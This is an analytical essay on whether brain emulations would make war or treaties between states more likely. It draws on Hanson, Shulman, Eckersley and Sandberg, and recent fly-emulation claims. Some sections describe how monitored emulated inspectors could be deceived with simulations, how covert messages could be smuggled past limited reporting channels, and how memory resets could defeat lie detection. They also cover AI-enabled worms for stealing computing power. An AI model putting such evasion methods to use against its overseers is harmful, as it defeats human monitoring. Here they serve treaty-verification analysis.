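C's offer to B works only if somebody makes C pay. A court could do this inside a city-state, but Hanson describes no court above the cities, and he thinks the global coordination needed to control reproduction is far beyond present abilities. In a review of the book, the political scientist Musgrave (2016) noted that its longest discussion of war takes up two and a half pages, and he thought Hanson had neglected the ways negotiations fail. Emulations would care about status, clan loyalty and intellectual property, which are hard to divide, and rivals who cannot divide what they want are more likely to fight over it. Once war is possible, rulers with coercive power may emerge to organise it, and Musgrave wanted an account of the state, which the book does not give.

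States can sometimes settle disputes without an enforcer. *Rationalist Explanations for War*, by the political scientist James Fearon, starts from the fact that fighting destroys things the two sides could have shared. *The Puzzle of War* gives an example in which the prize is worth 10 million gold pieces, the stronger side has a 60% chance of winning, and war costs each side 2 million. Fighting is therefore worth 4 million to the stronger side and 2 million to the weaker, and both prefer any split that gives them more than that. If the stronger side were instead a superorganism that did not mind its losses at all, fighting would be worth 6 million to it, but a split of 7 million to 3 million would still be better for both. On this reasoning, indifference to casualties gets the superorganism better terms without making war worthwhile, which supports Hanson against Shulman.

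The bargain breaks down if striking first gives a large enough advantage. If whoever attacks first wins nine times in ten, each side expects 9 − 2 = 7 million from attacking, and nobody can divide 10 million so that both get 7. Shulman's two powers were in roughly this position, because the first strike destroyed its victim completely. Hanson wrote in 1994 that emulation had "no clear military implications" beyond the speed of the transition and the general risks of change, since we can infer little from it about the relative cost of attack and defence. But his later prediction of a few dense cities does bear on that question. *Should We Let Uploaded Brains Take Over the World?*, in Scientific American, objected that a few big bombs could then kill the entire population. Although this concentration would make retaliation more frightening, it would also make a successful first strike easier.

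A bargain can also fail because one side is growing faster. Suppose the weaker side in the example will have a 90% chance of winning next year. Fighting will then be worth 7 million to it, so its rival can expect to keep no more than 3 million next year, but can get 4 million by fighting now. Both would be better off if the growing side promised to leave its rival 5 million, but next year it would have no reason to keep the promise. Firms could make the promise binding by signing a contract, but city-states could not.

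Biological humans would be the declining side. Hanson expects them to live on their investments while their share of total wealth shrinks, and suggests in the book's *Introduction* and opening chapters that the weak may be safe under the same institutions that the strong use to keep peace among themselves. He argued in 1994 that short people refrain from murdering tall people because blond people might be next. Baum (2017), in *The Social Science of Computerized Brains*, thought this too optimistic and expected emulations to trick or threaten humans out of their wealth. Hanson's argument depends on whether robbing one group would make the robbers feel less safe. It might if the victims were retired emulations, since most working emulations expect to retire. Robbing humans would probably worry emulations less, because humans are easier to single out and no emulation could become one.

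Hanson advised letting emulations live among humans and use the same banks and markets, because he observed that violence is more common between separated groups than between people who live and trade together. Clans might discourage war between city-states in a similar way. If the same thousand clans had members and investments in every city, an attack on any city would hurt clans that were powerful in the attacker's government. But the more a city suppressed clan loyalty to prevent nepotism, the less its officials would care about their fellow copies in other cities.

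## The view that the danger depends on computer security and on timing

Hanson's hope that shared investments would keep cities at peace assumes that investors can hold on to what they own. Their main asset in an economy of emulations would be computers, which a skilled intruder can take over from another continent. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, linked the risk closely to whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. They thought emulation would be comparatively safe if owners can enforce their property rights in CPU cycles (a processor's basic steps, used to measure computing power), but more likely to destabilise relations between states if cycles are easy to steal. They also thought the risk depends on the order in which the necessary technologies arrive.

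### What a thief of computing power would gain

Someone who breaks into a ministry's computers today can read its files or halt its payments, but he does not gain a workforce. If the ministry's staff were emulations running on those computers, an intruder could delete them, load copies of his own people and have the copies at work within minutes. He would gain workers, or soldiers to operate drones, in proportion to the computing power he took.

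Eckersley and Sandberg observed that malware could erase emulations and leave the hardware intact for the attacker to use. An invading army, by contrast, tends to damage the factories it wants and then has to govern people who resent it. Assassination might also become easier than among humans. A missile aimed at a general wrecks a building and comes from a launch site that satellites may have seen, whereas a program that deletes an emulated general might leave no such evidence.

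The gains could also build on each other. Suppose two countries have 100 units of computing power each, and one seizes a quarter of the other's in a single night. It now has 125 units to the victim's 75. If it uses its new workers to find more flaws and takes another quarter of what is left, the totals become about 144 and 56. After a third such seizure they are about 158 and 42, and the attacker has almost four times as much computing power as its victim.

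This changes the reason for attacking. In the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, a government struck only out of fear, because it lost something by starting a war. If a successful theft moves 25 units from the victim to the attacker and nobody can punish it, the attacker gains 25 by striking and nothing by waiting, so it should strike even if it is certain that its rival is peaceful.

Imperfect security can remove that motive. Let s be the chance that an intrusion succeeds, and suppose that a failed attempt costs the attacker 10 units in sanctions. Stealing 25 units is worthwhile when 25s is greater than 10(1 − s), or when s is above about 29%. If the owner can always notice the theft, cut the power and reinstall its own software within a day, the stolen machines might be worth only 1 unit to the thief, and the attack would be worthwhile only if s were above about 91%. On these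 invented numbers, quick recovery protects the owner even if many intrusions would succeed.

Eckersley and Sandberg's scenario "The Attacker Always Wins" is the worst case of this condition. If s is close to 1, penalties for failed attempts deter nobody, and the victim has to rely on retaliation, but it may no longer control the computers it would retaliate with. It could disconnect those computers from every network in advance, but then it could not use them to send an emulated inspector or negotiator abroad over a communication line. Backups would help only if the victim still had safe machines to run them on.

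An intruder might prefer copying people to deleting them. With the stored file of a weapons designer, he could start as many copies of her as he had computers for, question them all, and restart any that refused to answer, and the original might never learn of it.

Carboncopies, an organisation that promotes emulation research, has argued that a hostile emulation would be easy to spot. Its power consumption and hardware purchases would reveal it, the argument goes, unless it ran in one of the world's few very large data centres, which are under constant watch. This is a fair point about an emulation that buys its computers, but one that hijacked other people's computers would make no purchases, and its victims would pay for the electricity. Idle machines would draw more power once the emulation began to use them, but machines that were already busy might show little change.

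### Other routes to war

Eckersley and Sandberg also worried about dangers other than theft. A technological arms race might begin before anyone had a working emulation. If the winner could fill its computers with experts and attack first, a state that had fallen behind would have a reason to sabotage the leading laboratory. Once emulations existed, humans might react violently to their growing power, especially if wages fell as far as Shulman and Hanson expect. Emulations might also distrust each other and fall into a security dilemma. Network defence is prone to such dilemmas, because a state that breaks into a rival's systems to look for signs of a coming attack also gains the access it would need to launch its own. Human leaders might also have too little time to negotiate with minds that run much faster than theirs.

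Writers including Eckersley and Sandberg have also warned of inequality, power struggles, strongly loyal emulations who are willing to die, and new forms of racism, xenophobia and religious prejudice. Better computer security would help with only some of these problems. It would make a lead in emulation less useful for attack, which should calm the arms race. But it would not help workers who lost their jobs to copies of another person, and their government might fall to a party that promised to switch the copies off.

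### Whether to publish the technology

Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on publication also depends on computer security. Making the technology open appears to make it safer if owners can keep the computers that run emulations secure, but may make it more dangerous if computer insecurity is deep and unavoidable.

Openness might help. If one firm learned to emulate brains in secret and stayed two years ahead of everyone else, it could fill rented computers with copies of its own staff, and other firms and governments could only guess how strong it had become. Publication would let many countries start at about the same time, and outsiders could search the code for flaws and hidden instructions.

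If computers were insecure, publishing an emulation would also help criminals, because a gang that broke into a data centre could profit by running the free emulation there as skilled labour. If most countries ran the same published code, a single undiscovered flaw could expose them all at once. Eckersley and Sandberg pointed to some arguments that computers can be made secure enough, so they tentatively favoured open scientific methods and free software that anyone may inspect and change.

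Openness would make it harder to slow down experiments on emulated minds, even if nobody stole anything. Shulman expected firms to search for profitable alterations to these minds, and an agreement to go slowly would have to bind everyone capable of running such experiments. One licensed company would be easier to hold to that limit than thousands of laboratories, but it would have the kind of lead that publication is supposed to prevent.

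The evidence available in 2026 gives little reason to assume that computing power is hard to steal. Researchers have built a worm, a program that spreads by itself between machines, and it plans its next attacks by running freely available language models on the computers it infects. It spread through a network of Windows, Linux and smaller connected devices by exploiting flaws that are common in company networks, and each new infection cost the attacker nothing extra. *Assessing the Risk of AI Enabled Computer Worms*, from the research group GovAI, models how AI could help attackers build data-destroying worms like WannaCry and NotPetya. It singles out "elite exploits", which spread without any action by a user, give the attacker extensive control and work against widely used software. None of this shows that the attacker always wins, because a careful owner could fix the flaws used in the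 worm experiment, and a data centre full of emulations would presumably be better protected than an office network. But attackers may improve. A contributor to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a thread on a science-fiction forum, expected capable non-human AI to exist well before emulations and to find hacking or enslaving them relatively easy. The case for open publication therefore looks weaker than it did in 2014, unless the computers that matter are much better protected than ordinary ones.

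### Why a late arrival would be abrupt

Eckersley and Sandberg concluded that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its impact more gradual. If the neuroscience needed to turn a scan into a working model is the last requirement to be met, computers will have kept improving in the meantime, and emulations will be able to use the computing power that has built up. This built-up computing power is called a hardware overhang.

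Suppose that computing halves in price every two years, and that an emulation would cost $1 million in the year computers first become good enough. If the neuroscience is ready that year, $1 million pays for one emulation. If it is ready 20 years later, the price has halved ten times and the same money pays for 1,024. A government with a billion-dollar computing centre could then go from no emulated soldiers to a million about as fast as it could copy the files. It might instead run fewer emulations at much higher speeds, if it could divide the work of each brain among many more processors.

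Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, tried to estimate how large the overhang might be. In each of 100,000 runs, he drew random values for the level of detail an emulation needs, the project's budget, the future growth of computing power, and the time that scanning and neuroscience would take. He recorded which technology arrived last and the "overshoot", meaning the number of emulations that $1 million could run when the technology first worked. The older price data in the table come from an earlier version of the model.

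| Last to arrive | Share of runs | Share with older price data | Likely character of the arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | 56% | 32% | Plenty of warning, and at most one emulation per $1 million |
| Neuroscience | 35% | 51% | Possibly sudden, with a large overshoot |
| Scanning | 8% | 17% | Possibly a large overshoot, with few brains as templates |

If hardware is the last requirement to be met, the public can watch emulations of smaller animals working for years before anyone can afford a human one. A breakthrough in neuroscience could come after a long period without visible progress, when few governments are still paying attention. Typical runs had an overshoot below 1,000, but the extreme ones reached many billions. Sandberg was unsure how seriously to take those extremes, and he warned that the model largely combines his own guesses. The shares changed when he used different price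 data, which supports his caution.

In the model, faster progress in neuroscience would bring emulation forward and shrink the overhang if neuroscience was going to be the last technology ready, but it would not bring emulation forward if hardware was going to be last. Faster progress in chips tends to enlarge the overhang. An early date does not guarantee a gradual change, since Sandberg found that the runs in which hardware came last tended to produce emulation later.

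Eckersley and Sandberg's second, weaker claim about order was that it might be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them, because the initial population of emulations would then be larger. If laboratories had already scanned ten thousand people when the first working model appeared, emulations of all ten thousand could start running in the same month. If the model came first, whoever completed the first scan could fill the world's spare computers with copies of one person, and Shulman's superorganism would have no competitors at the start.

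This advice is in tension with the advice to avoid an overhang. If many brains are scanned before anyone understands them, neuroscience comes last, and in that case Sandberg's model allows a sudden breakthrough and a large overshoot. Emulations of ten thousand founders might all arrive at once, with enormous numbers of copies. And if a single government owned all the scans, it could still decide to run only one of them.

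### Whether to speed the research up

Much of the debate about hurrying concerns how emulation would affect the arrival of de novo AI. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported an informal poll at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI. The vast majority of participants thought emulation would provide a safer route to AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI with roughly the breadth of human ability).

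She considered three ways emulations might help. Psychologists already know a good deal about people, so a laboratory could choose its candidates carefully and design institutions that gave emulations good reason to behave well. Emulations could also supervise the stranger AI systems that came later, because they could run fast and in many copies. A thousand copies of a trusted engineer could each watch one part of a new system and read its output as it appeared. Finally, fast emulations would do much more thinking per unit of computing power, which would favour AI built on deep theoretical understanding over AI built by adding hardware until something worked.

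Two years after the poll, the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with the risks of AI, held a two-day workshop that came out narrowly against speeding up emulation. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote the report on it. The participants put the chance that brain-inspired, or "neuromorphic", AI would arrive before emulation at 85%. Such AI borrows the brain's methods without copying a particular person. They reasoned that emulating a brain would require learning what its parts do and how to imitate neurons, and that AI developers could use this knowledge before the emulation was finished. They also put the chance of a good outcome at roughly 14% if de novo AI came first.

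Both figures are best read as a record of one small group's judgements in 2011, and by the report's own account the method of eliciting them had many shortcomings. The deciding consideration was that the participants expected work on emulation, if it had any effect, to bring machine superintelligence sooner, leaving less time to prepare. When a reader asked whether the same argument counted against speeding up de novo AI, the institute answered that it did.

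The two groups did not necessarily disagree. The 2009 poll was about whether emulation would be a safer route, and the 2011 workshop was about whether to push for emulation when doing so might produce something else. Suppose a research drive ensured that either emulation or brain-inspired AI came before de novo AI. Emulation would come first only 15% of the time, by the workshop's estimate. If brain-inspired AI had a 5% chance of ending well, emulation would need a 65% chance for the drive to match the 14% chance of a good outcome without it. If brain-inspired AI had a 10% chance, emulation would need about 37%. The workshop's conclusion therefore depends heavily on how much worse brain-inspired AI is than the alternative.

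*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) lists three reasons Bostrom gave for thinking emulation safer than other routes: humans and emulations could understand each other, emulations should inherit human values, and the transition would be slower. According to the review, it is easy to find flaws in each. Bostrom himself warned that emulations might inherit people's darker motives, and that AI built from scratch would still arrive afterwards, so the world would have to survive two transitions.

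Whether two upheavals are worse than one depends on how dangerous the second would be on its own. Suppose the arrival of emulations has a 20% chance of ending in disaster. Someone who accepts the workshop's 14% chance that de novo AI goes well should still want emulation first if it would raise that chance above 17.5%, because 0.8 × 17.5% is 14%. Someone who puts the chance at 90% should not want emulation first, because the overall chance of success could then be at most 80%.

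Some readers of the report also argued that a group well ahead in emulation would have no strong reason to rush into building AI and could take a great deal of subjective time to think. Others replied that reckless developers would have fast emulations too, so the extra time would help only if the cautious group controlled most of the emulations, which seemed unlikely. For states, the benefit would therefore depend on one side achieving dominance, which its rivals would have strong reason to prevent.

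More recently, the prospect of an early AGI has revived interest in developing emulation quickly. Foresight Institute's *2024 Foresight Neurotech, BCI and WBE for Safe AI Workshop* (2024) considered whether a much faster programme could produce human-like software minds in time to reduce the danger from unaligned AI, meaning AI whose aims conflict with people's. According to *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, another workshop rated emulation as potentially neuroscience's most useful contribution to AI safety but also the least technically feasible.

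### The argument that the research is harmful

A recent forum post, *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, turns the workshop's worry into a general objection. The post requires a whole brain emulation to behave "truly as a human" even over long periods. It argues that to meet that standard, researchers would first have to produce partial emulations, which would give AI developers dangerous capabilities. It compares this to AI safety research on early versions of AGI, which in the author's view sped up AI without working out how to make it safe. Safety researchers could not solve the problem by working in secret, because a small group working alone would probably fail.

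If this is right, it undermines Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on openness even in a world with perfectly secure computers, because an AI company would not need to steal a partial emulation that a laboratory had published. At an event summarised in Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*, Tallinn raised the related possibility that there might be very capable emulations that are not quite human, and that giving up part of an emulation's humanity might bring some other advantage. Rival states or firms could then feel pressure to make that trade.

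One respondent accepted most of the post's argument but defended connectomics, the mapping of the brain's wiring. The respondent thought the danger lay mainly in learning how the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) figures out things that nobody knew before. A map of the whole brain would reveal little about that, since smaller studies have already examined pieces of cortex in detail. It could reveal much more about the few thousand groups of neurons that produce innate drives such as compassion, and that knowledge might help researchers give an AI a good character. A crude emulation that reproduced only what somebody already knew would add little to what language models can do.

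The respondent also doubted that anyone could emulate a brain without understanding it, because simulating even a simple chip transistor by transistor is impractical. The respondent said that the fastest modern computer could not run the 1972 video game *Pong* that way in real time. Sandberg and Bostrom had expected a model of the parts to be enough. If the respondent is right, scanned brains would be useless until neuroscientists understood how the brain works, and by then AI developers would have that knowledge too.

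The post's author replied that the argument applied to projects meant to produce a complete emulation, and that mapping alone would not produce one. The author was unsure whether such maps would help AI developers. But researchers and funders had too often persuaded themselves that a small acceleration of AI was worth the gain in safety, and the author wanted that record to count heavily even against a project that looked good on its merits. The respondent thought this went too far, because speeding up AI should count heavily against a project without automatically ruling it out, and funders still have to examine each proposal.

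## The view that emulations could make treaties enforceable

Shulman expected superorganisms to be dangerous to their neighbours, but he also thought they could enforce treaties that today's governments cannot. Two hostile states could each copy an inspector they trusted, send the copies throughout the other's territory, and reset them before they could bring any secrets home. Copying and resetting would then help keep the peace, even though they also weaken deterrence.

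### Why rivals would want a treaty

Besides war, Shulman gave a slower danger as a reason to want a treaty. In a market where wages barely cover the rent of a computer, a lineage that falls slightly behind its competitors can no longer afford to run, so it may have to accept risky changes to its members' minds. Suppose engineers find an alteration that raises output by 10% but has a 5% chance of changing what the altered minds care about. Every lineage adopts it because its competitors will. After 40 such alterations, each emulation produces about 45 times as much as before, and the chance that a given lineage still has its original values is about 13%. Shulman feared that such competition could end in a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless.

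In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described how an economy could go on growing after nobody in it was conscious. An emulation might hire a specialised program to do her arithmetic, another to choose her words, and eventually one to make her personal decisions, because each does the job better than she can. In his essay on the singleton, Bostrom also cited a model by Hanson in which rival colonisers of space use up its resources in the race to claim them. He thought a singleton could prevent that.

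Competition may do less damage to values than this suggests. In *Why might the future be good?*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano (2013) argued that evolution does not favour self-interest, because anyone who cares about the future has a reason to survive and gather resources, whatever they want the resources for. Suppose one lineage wants to fill the world with music and another wants only to grow. If both invest everything while their wealth doubles 20 times, they end up equally rich, and the first can then spend its fortune on music. If the first instead spends 5% of its wealth on music in each doubling period, it ends up with about 36% of its rival's wealth. This kind of selection therefore favours lineages that delay spending, which can include those that value music.

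Only a lineage with capital can wait, since one that lives on subsistence wages has nothing to invest. The lineage must also keep its savings safe from thieves while it waits. Patience does not prevent accidents like the ones in Shulman's argument unless the lineage is rich enough to refuse risky alterations. If Christiano is right, the erosion of values is a weaker motive for a treaty than Shulman thought, but patient lineages would still want to avoid an arms race.

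### How the inspections would work

Suppose two states, North and South, want to ban software that erases or seizes another country's emulations. Such a ban would be hard to enforce through ordinary inspection. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) points out that inspectors at an AI data centre would find no physical traces separating permitted computations from forbidden ones. North's inspector would have to read South's programs as they ran. She would then learn the weaknesses in South's defences, so South would have good reason to refuse the inspection.

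Shulman's solution begins by stationing a joint team in each of South's 10,000 data centres. Each team would have one copy of an inspector from North and one copy of an inspector from South, and North would accept the same arrangement. Copies made from the same well-tested saved state would be equally loyal.

The team would live inside an open-source program designed to protect them from tampering. Both governments could read the program in advance and check that neither of them could use it to alter an inspector's memory or orders. The members would also examine the same feeds from cameras and other sensors, which would make it hard for North's inspector to invent a discovery or for South's to deny one.

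Each member of the team could warn the outside world independently, so one honest member would be enough to raise the alarm. If the team had to agree before reporting, South's inspector could protect her government by refusing.

All messages would be short and public, so that an inspector could not hide a secret in a routine report. The number of possible messages would have to be strictly limited. If each team could send one of 16 possible messages each day, the 10,000 teams could smuggle out about 1.8 megabytes a year, enough to describe many flaws in South's software. If the only messages were "clear" and "violation", an inspector could send a code only by raising false alarms, which everybody would notice.

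Finally, the teams would regularly return to their saved states and forget what they had seen. Shulman thought each country could then admit inspectors without fearing that what the inspectors had learned would help an attacker, except when the other countries were punishing it for a violation.

Resetting has a drawback that Shulman did not discuss. An inspector who forgets the previous day cannot notice that a locked cabinet has moved overnight, so a cheat could spread the forbidden work over many days without any single day looking suspicious. The teams could leave sealed notes for their successors, but South would then have to worry about someone stealing them.

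### What a cheat could still do

North can read the inspection program to learn what it ought to do, but in South's data centres the program may be running on South's computers. Unlike a human inspector, who can walk around a building, an emulated inspector may know only what reaches her through a cable. South could show her a convincing simulation of an innocent laboratory. It could also steal her file and rehearse the deception on a copy, restarting the copy whenever she became suspicious and revising the simulation until she believed it. The final simulation would probably fool all her other copies.

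Engineers already have a partial defence against this in the trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that even the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read or alter. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains that parties that distrust each other can inspect a program's code in advance, then rely on hardware features to run it faithfully and without leaks. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers using trusted execution environments to test AI models under a treaty. It judges that the technical security of basic tests is nearly solved in theory, but warns that existing hardware may not be secure enough for use between states. Even in a data centre that both sides trusted, they might struggle to prove that the model being tested was the right one. North would similarly struggle to prove that the officials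 its inspectors questioned were the ones who actually governed South.

Seals and cameras around the machines could add protection, and so could random checks. North could bring ten sealed computers for its inspectors, and South could pick nine at random to take apart. If North had hidden a transmitter in one of the ten, South would have a 90% chance of opening that computer, though its engineers might still miss a transmitter they did not know how to look for.

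None of this helps at a site that the inspectors do not know about. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) notes that nuclear inspections relied partly on the assumption that national intelligence agencies would discover secret facilities, which they did not do in Iraq. North could make as many copies of its inspectors as its computers could run, but it would still have to know where to send them.

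Shulman's inspectors would also test every member of the population, which might lead them to someone who knew about a hidden site. Bostrom thought reliable lie detection would be extremely useful for this purpose, but he saw how a government could defeat it. A leader could order subordinates to build the weapon and conceal the work even from her, then erase her own memory of the order. An emulated leader could do this with an ordinary reset. She could save herself at nine o'clock, give the order at ten, then return to the nine o'clock state and sincerely deny having given it. Regular questioning would therefore have to begin before any government could make such arrangements. Inspectors might notice the missing hour only if they were already logging every official's resets.

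The parties would also have to agree on who builds the system. Peterson, Miller and Duettmann proposed something similar in *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks* for weapons made with advanced nanotechnology. Automated monitors would watch the laboratories and each other, and would reveal to people only the kinds of findings that everyone had agreed in advance to report. Developers would design the monitors in public so that each country could look for hidden instructions, and the participating countries would all deploy them at once so that none got a head start.

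All of this requires trustworthy computers, as Peterson and her co-authors acknowledge. They think that engineers have known most of the necessary techniques since the 1960s and 1970s, but that the industry has built trillions of dollars' worth of systems on foundations nobody can secure. They expect a major breach would only lead people to spend more on familiar methods. They also describe ThinThread, an experimental system at the US National Security Agency that kept personal data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to suspect a serious crime. The agency cancelled it just before the September 2001 attacks and eventually adopted a similar system without those protections. A frightened government might likewise insist on keeping its inspectors' memories.

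### Dividing the gains and punishing a breach

Bostrom treated inspection as one part of a larger problem, which he called unification by treaty. The gains from agreement could be enormous. States could avoid wars, develop more advanced AI without rushing, settle space at a sensible pace and guarantee everyone a decent standard of living. Governments today miss out on smaller gains from cooperation, such as reducing overfishing and pollution, and he asked whether digital minds would do better.

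The parties to a treaty might fail to agree on how to divide its gains. In Bostrom's example, two people could make a dollar together, but each insists on sixty cents, so neither gets anything. He thought some machine minds might be able to bind themselves unbreakably to such a demand and prove that they had done so. North might train an emulated negotiator to refuse any treaty that gave North less than 99% of the gains, save her in that frame of mind, and let South question copies of her until South was sure she would never give in. South would then do best to accept 1%. If South had prepared an equally stubborn negotiator, there would be no treaty. Bostrom hoped that a shared idea of fairness would give both sides an obvious division to settle on, but he thought it unclear where such bargaining would end.

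Detection alone is enough to protect some treaties, because a state that cheats loses the benefits when the others withdraw. It is not enough if cheating brings an advantage so large that the cheat no longer cares what the others do. For example, North might be alerted to South's erasing software only an hour before the software reached North's population. For such cases, Bostrom suggested an independent agency with enough military strength to enforce the treaty against any signatory. All the signatories would oversee the agency's design.

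An agency like that could also hold a growing state to a promise to spare its declining rival, which would remove one reason for war. But the agency would have to be stronger than every state it policed, which would make it a singleton, and nobody could correct it if its designers had made a mistake. Shulman's joint teams were also meant to grow into a singleton as more states joined. He acknowledged that superorganisms would reduce the risks of unrestrained competition but increase the risk that one set of objectionable values would prevail everywhere.

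### Before the first inspection

The scheme cannot start until both states have emulated inspectors they trust, secure computers to run them on and a fairly complete list of each other's data centres. Shulman's version also assumes that copies from a single superorganism already staff each government. By then the dangerous period has begun, because any state that can copy inspectors can also copy soldiers and hackers.

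Much then depends on how long the preparations take. If the chance of war is 2% a month and the two states need three years to set up inspections, they have about a 48% chance of finishing before a war starts. If fast emulations could do the work in three months, the chance would be about 94%. But the same emulations could be designing weapons, and if that raised the monthly risk of war in proportion to the time saved, the states would gain nothing from the speed.

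A leading state might prefer not to sign a treaty. Bostrom observed that when research runs thousands of times faster than today, a lead of a few days might be enough for total victory, unless rivals could copy each breakthrough as quickly. Suppose the leader thinks it has an 80% chance of winning all the world's resources and a 20% chance of ending up with none, and a treaty would give it 60%. It will refuse if it values resources in proportion to their amount, but sign if 60% would satisfy 95% of its wishes. Inspections are therefore easiest to agree on among states with limited ambitions, which are also the least likely to need them.

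Shulman worried that competition might change the emulations' values before they could cooperate. He advised choosing the first people to emulate carefully, testing them and encouraging their benevolence, so that any singleton their copies formed would stay closer to human values.

States could start building some of the tools for enforcing treaties before emulations arrive. According to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, verifying rules on the most computation-heavy AI development would mostly raise problems that nuclear arms control has already overcome, given certain preparations. The main preparation is to build verification mechanisms into the chips. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* describes a proposal for programmable devices that would also block forbidden computations. If such chips were already standard when emulations arrived, inspectors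 would have less to build. The chips would be most useful for limiting the number of emulations a state could run, and much less useful against the erasing software, which a small team might write on older machines.

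## The view that emulations will come too late or cost too much to matter

Shulman's inspection scheme would need thousands of emulated inspectors, and his superorganisms and Hanson's clans would need millions of members. According to a recent argument, no such populations will exist when it matters, because other kinds of AI will arrive first and be far cheaper to run. If so, emulations will neither upset relations between rivals nor steady them. The fullest statement of this view is *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong by the user djbinder. Its subject is whether emulations could make the arrival of advanced AI safer. It does not discuss war or treaties, but its estimates of cost and timing bear on both. djbinder presents the figures as rough. The AI model Claude helped with them and wrote most of the appendices, which contain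 much of the arithmetic.

### What researchers have built so far

The roundworm *C. elegans* has about 300 neurons, and biologists published its wiring in 1986. Forty years later, nobody has a complete emulation of it. The most advanced attempt, BAAIWorm, models 136 of the neurons in a simulated body with 96 muscles, which crawls in a realistic zigzag. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the builders checked their neuron models against recordings from five representative cells, then adjusted the synapses until the network's activity resembled that of live worms. The synapse strengths therefore fit worms in general well but do not come from any particular worm.

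Wiring alone is also an unreliable guide to what a brain does. In an experiment that Zanichelli and colleagues discuss, researchers used light to activate neurons in live worms and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often differed from predictions based on the wiring diagram, because neurons also release chemicals that act outside synapses.

Work on the fruit fly has attracted more attention. In 2024 Philip Shiu and his colleagues published a model of the whole fly brain that predicted which neurons respond to the taste of sugar or water. In March 2026 Eon Systems, a San Francisco company where Shiu is a senior scientist, connected this model to a simulated body and announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. (Shiu is also one of Zanichelli's co-authors and owns shares in Eon.) According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit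 fly*, the model covers over 125,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. Eon's video shows the fly walking, rubbing its front feet together and drinking from a bowl. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* reported that a co-founder called it the first whole-brain emulation with a body to produce several behaviours.

Many neuroscientists were unconvinced. In *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet*, some asked where the data were and how the brain could control a body when Eon seemed to have no model of the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Eon's Michael Andregg conceded in Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* that the company could not trace the real motor neurons because nobody had scanned the body. Eon had instead linked the brain's known movement signals to an existing body model. Carboncopies objected that a body model that can already balance,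 walk and groom can make almost any input, even random signals, look like fly behaviour.

Two weeks after Eon's announcement, another group made the same point by training a network based on the worm's wiring to control a fly's body. The body walked, as The Transmitter reported in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. A review of the paper, *The digital sphinx*, in the journal eLife called it a reduction to triviality of Eon's "grandiose claims". The experiment shows that a video of a walking fly is very weak evidence for Eon's brain model, though it does not prove the model wrong.

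Better maps will remove some of these gaps. In 2026 the Janelia research campus, with help from Google, released a map of the wiring of a male fly's entire central nervous system, which has over 166,000 neurons according to Tom's Hardware (*Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*). Programmers soon posted videos of virtual flies playing computer games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, Mineault (2026) examined the code he could find and concluded that nobody has uploaded a fly. He found that most of the demonstrations do not run a full loop from sensation to movement, and that the fly that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had learned a single track and made little use of what it saw.

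A mouse has more than 500 times as many neurons as a fly, and the largest densely mapped piece of mouse brain is about 0.2% of the whole. Schons's *Building Brains on a Computer* cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million, and that paying people to correct the software's tracing would cost another $7–21 billion. AI is quickly reducing the cost of correction, but researchers have fully checked 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the cubic millimetre of human cortex they have imaged.

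### Why a model with fixed synapses cannot learn

Learning strengthens or weakens synapses, sometimes for a lifetime. In a simple example, a neuron brings a name to mind when its input reaches 1. Before an introduction, seeing a stranger's face supplies 0.6, so no name comes to mind. The introduction strengthens the synapse until the face supplies 1.1, and from then on seeing the face is enough to recall the name. In a model with fixed synapses, the face would still supply 0.6 after any number of introductions. The model could hold the name briefly through continuing activity, much as people repeat a phone number to themselves, but it would keep no trace of the name once that activity stopped.

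Most demonstrations of brain emulation leave out long-term changes to synapses, as do the hardware estimates by Zanichelli and colleagues, who note that such an emulation could not form new memories. Djbinder expects it to behave plausibly for seconds or minutes at most. An emulated negotiator with this limitation would forget the other side's offer before she could draft a reply. She would be no use even for the jobs of less than an hour that Shulman had in mind for his short-lived workers.

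The missing rules are hard to find because microscopes that show enough detail destroy the tissue, so nobody can look at the same synapses before and after a day of learning. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and examine different ones at different times. Djbinder estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many are needed.

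Small errors in the rules might matter a lot. Antidepressants, lost sleep and single genetic differences all affect how people learn and feel, through the molecular machinery that the rules describe. An emulation with slightly wrong rules might be recognisably the same person but with a different temperament. Djbinder thinks it quite possible that the first attempts would produce "someone who is effectively drunk or insane".

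### What one emulation would cost

The estimate begins with memory. A human brain has about 170 trillion synapses. In a model that can learn, recording the current state of each synapse takes roughly 20 to 30 bytes, or 3 to 5 petabytes in all (a petabyte is a million gigabytes). An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, holds 80 gigabytes. Djbinder concludes that one emulation would need computing capacity equal to 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, and assumes that each rents for $2 an hour.

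| Treatment of the weakest synapses | Memory | H100-equivalents | Cost per hour | Emulations on 40 million H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discard most of them | about 1 petabyte | 10,000 | $20,000 | 4,000 |
| Discard some of them | about 2 petabytes | 20,000 | $40,000 | 2,000 |
| Keep them all | about 3.5 petabytes | 40,000 | $80,000 | 1,000 |

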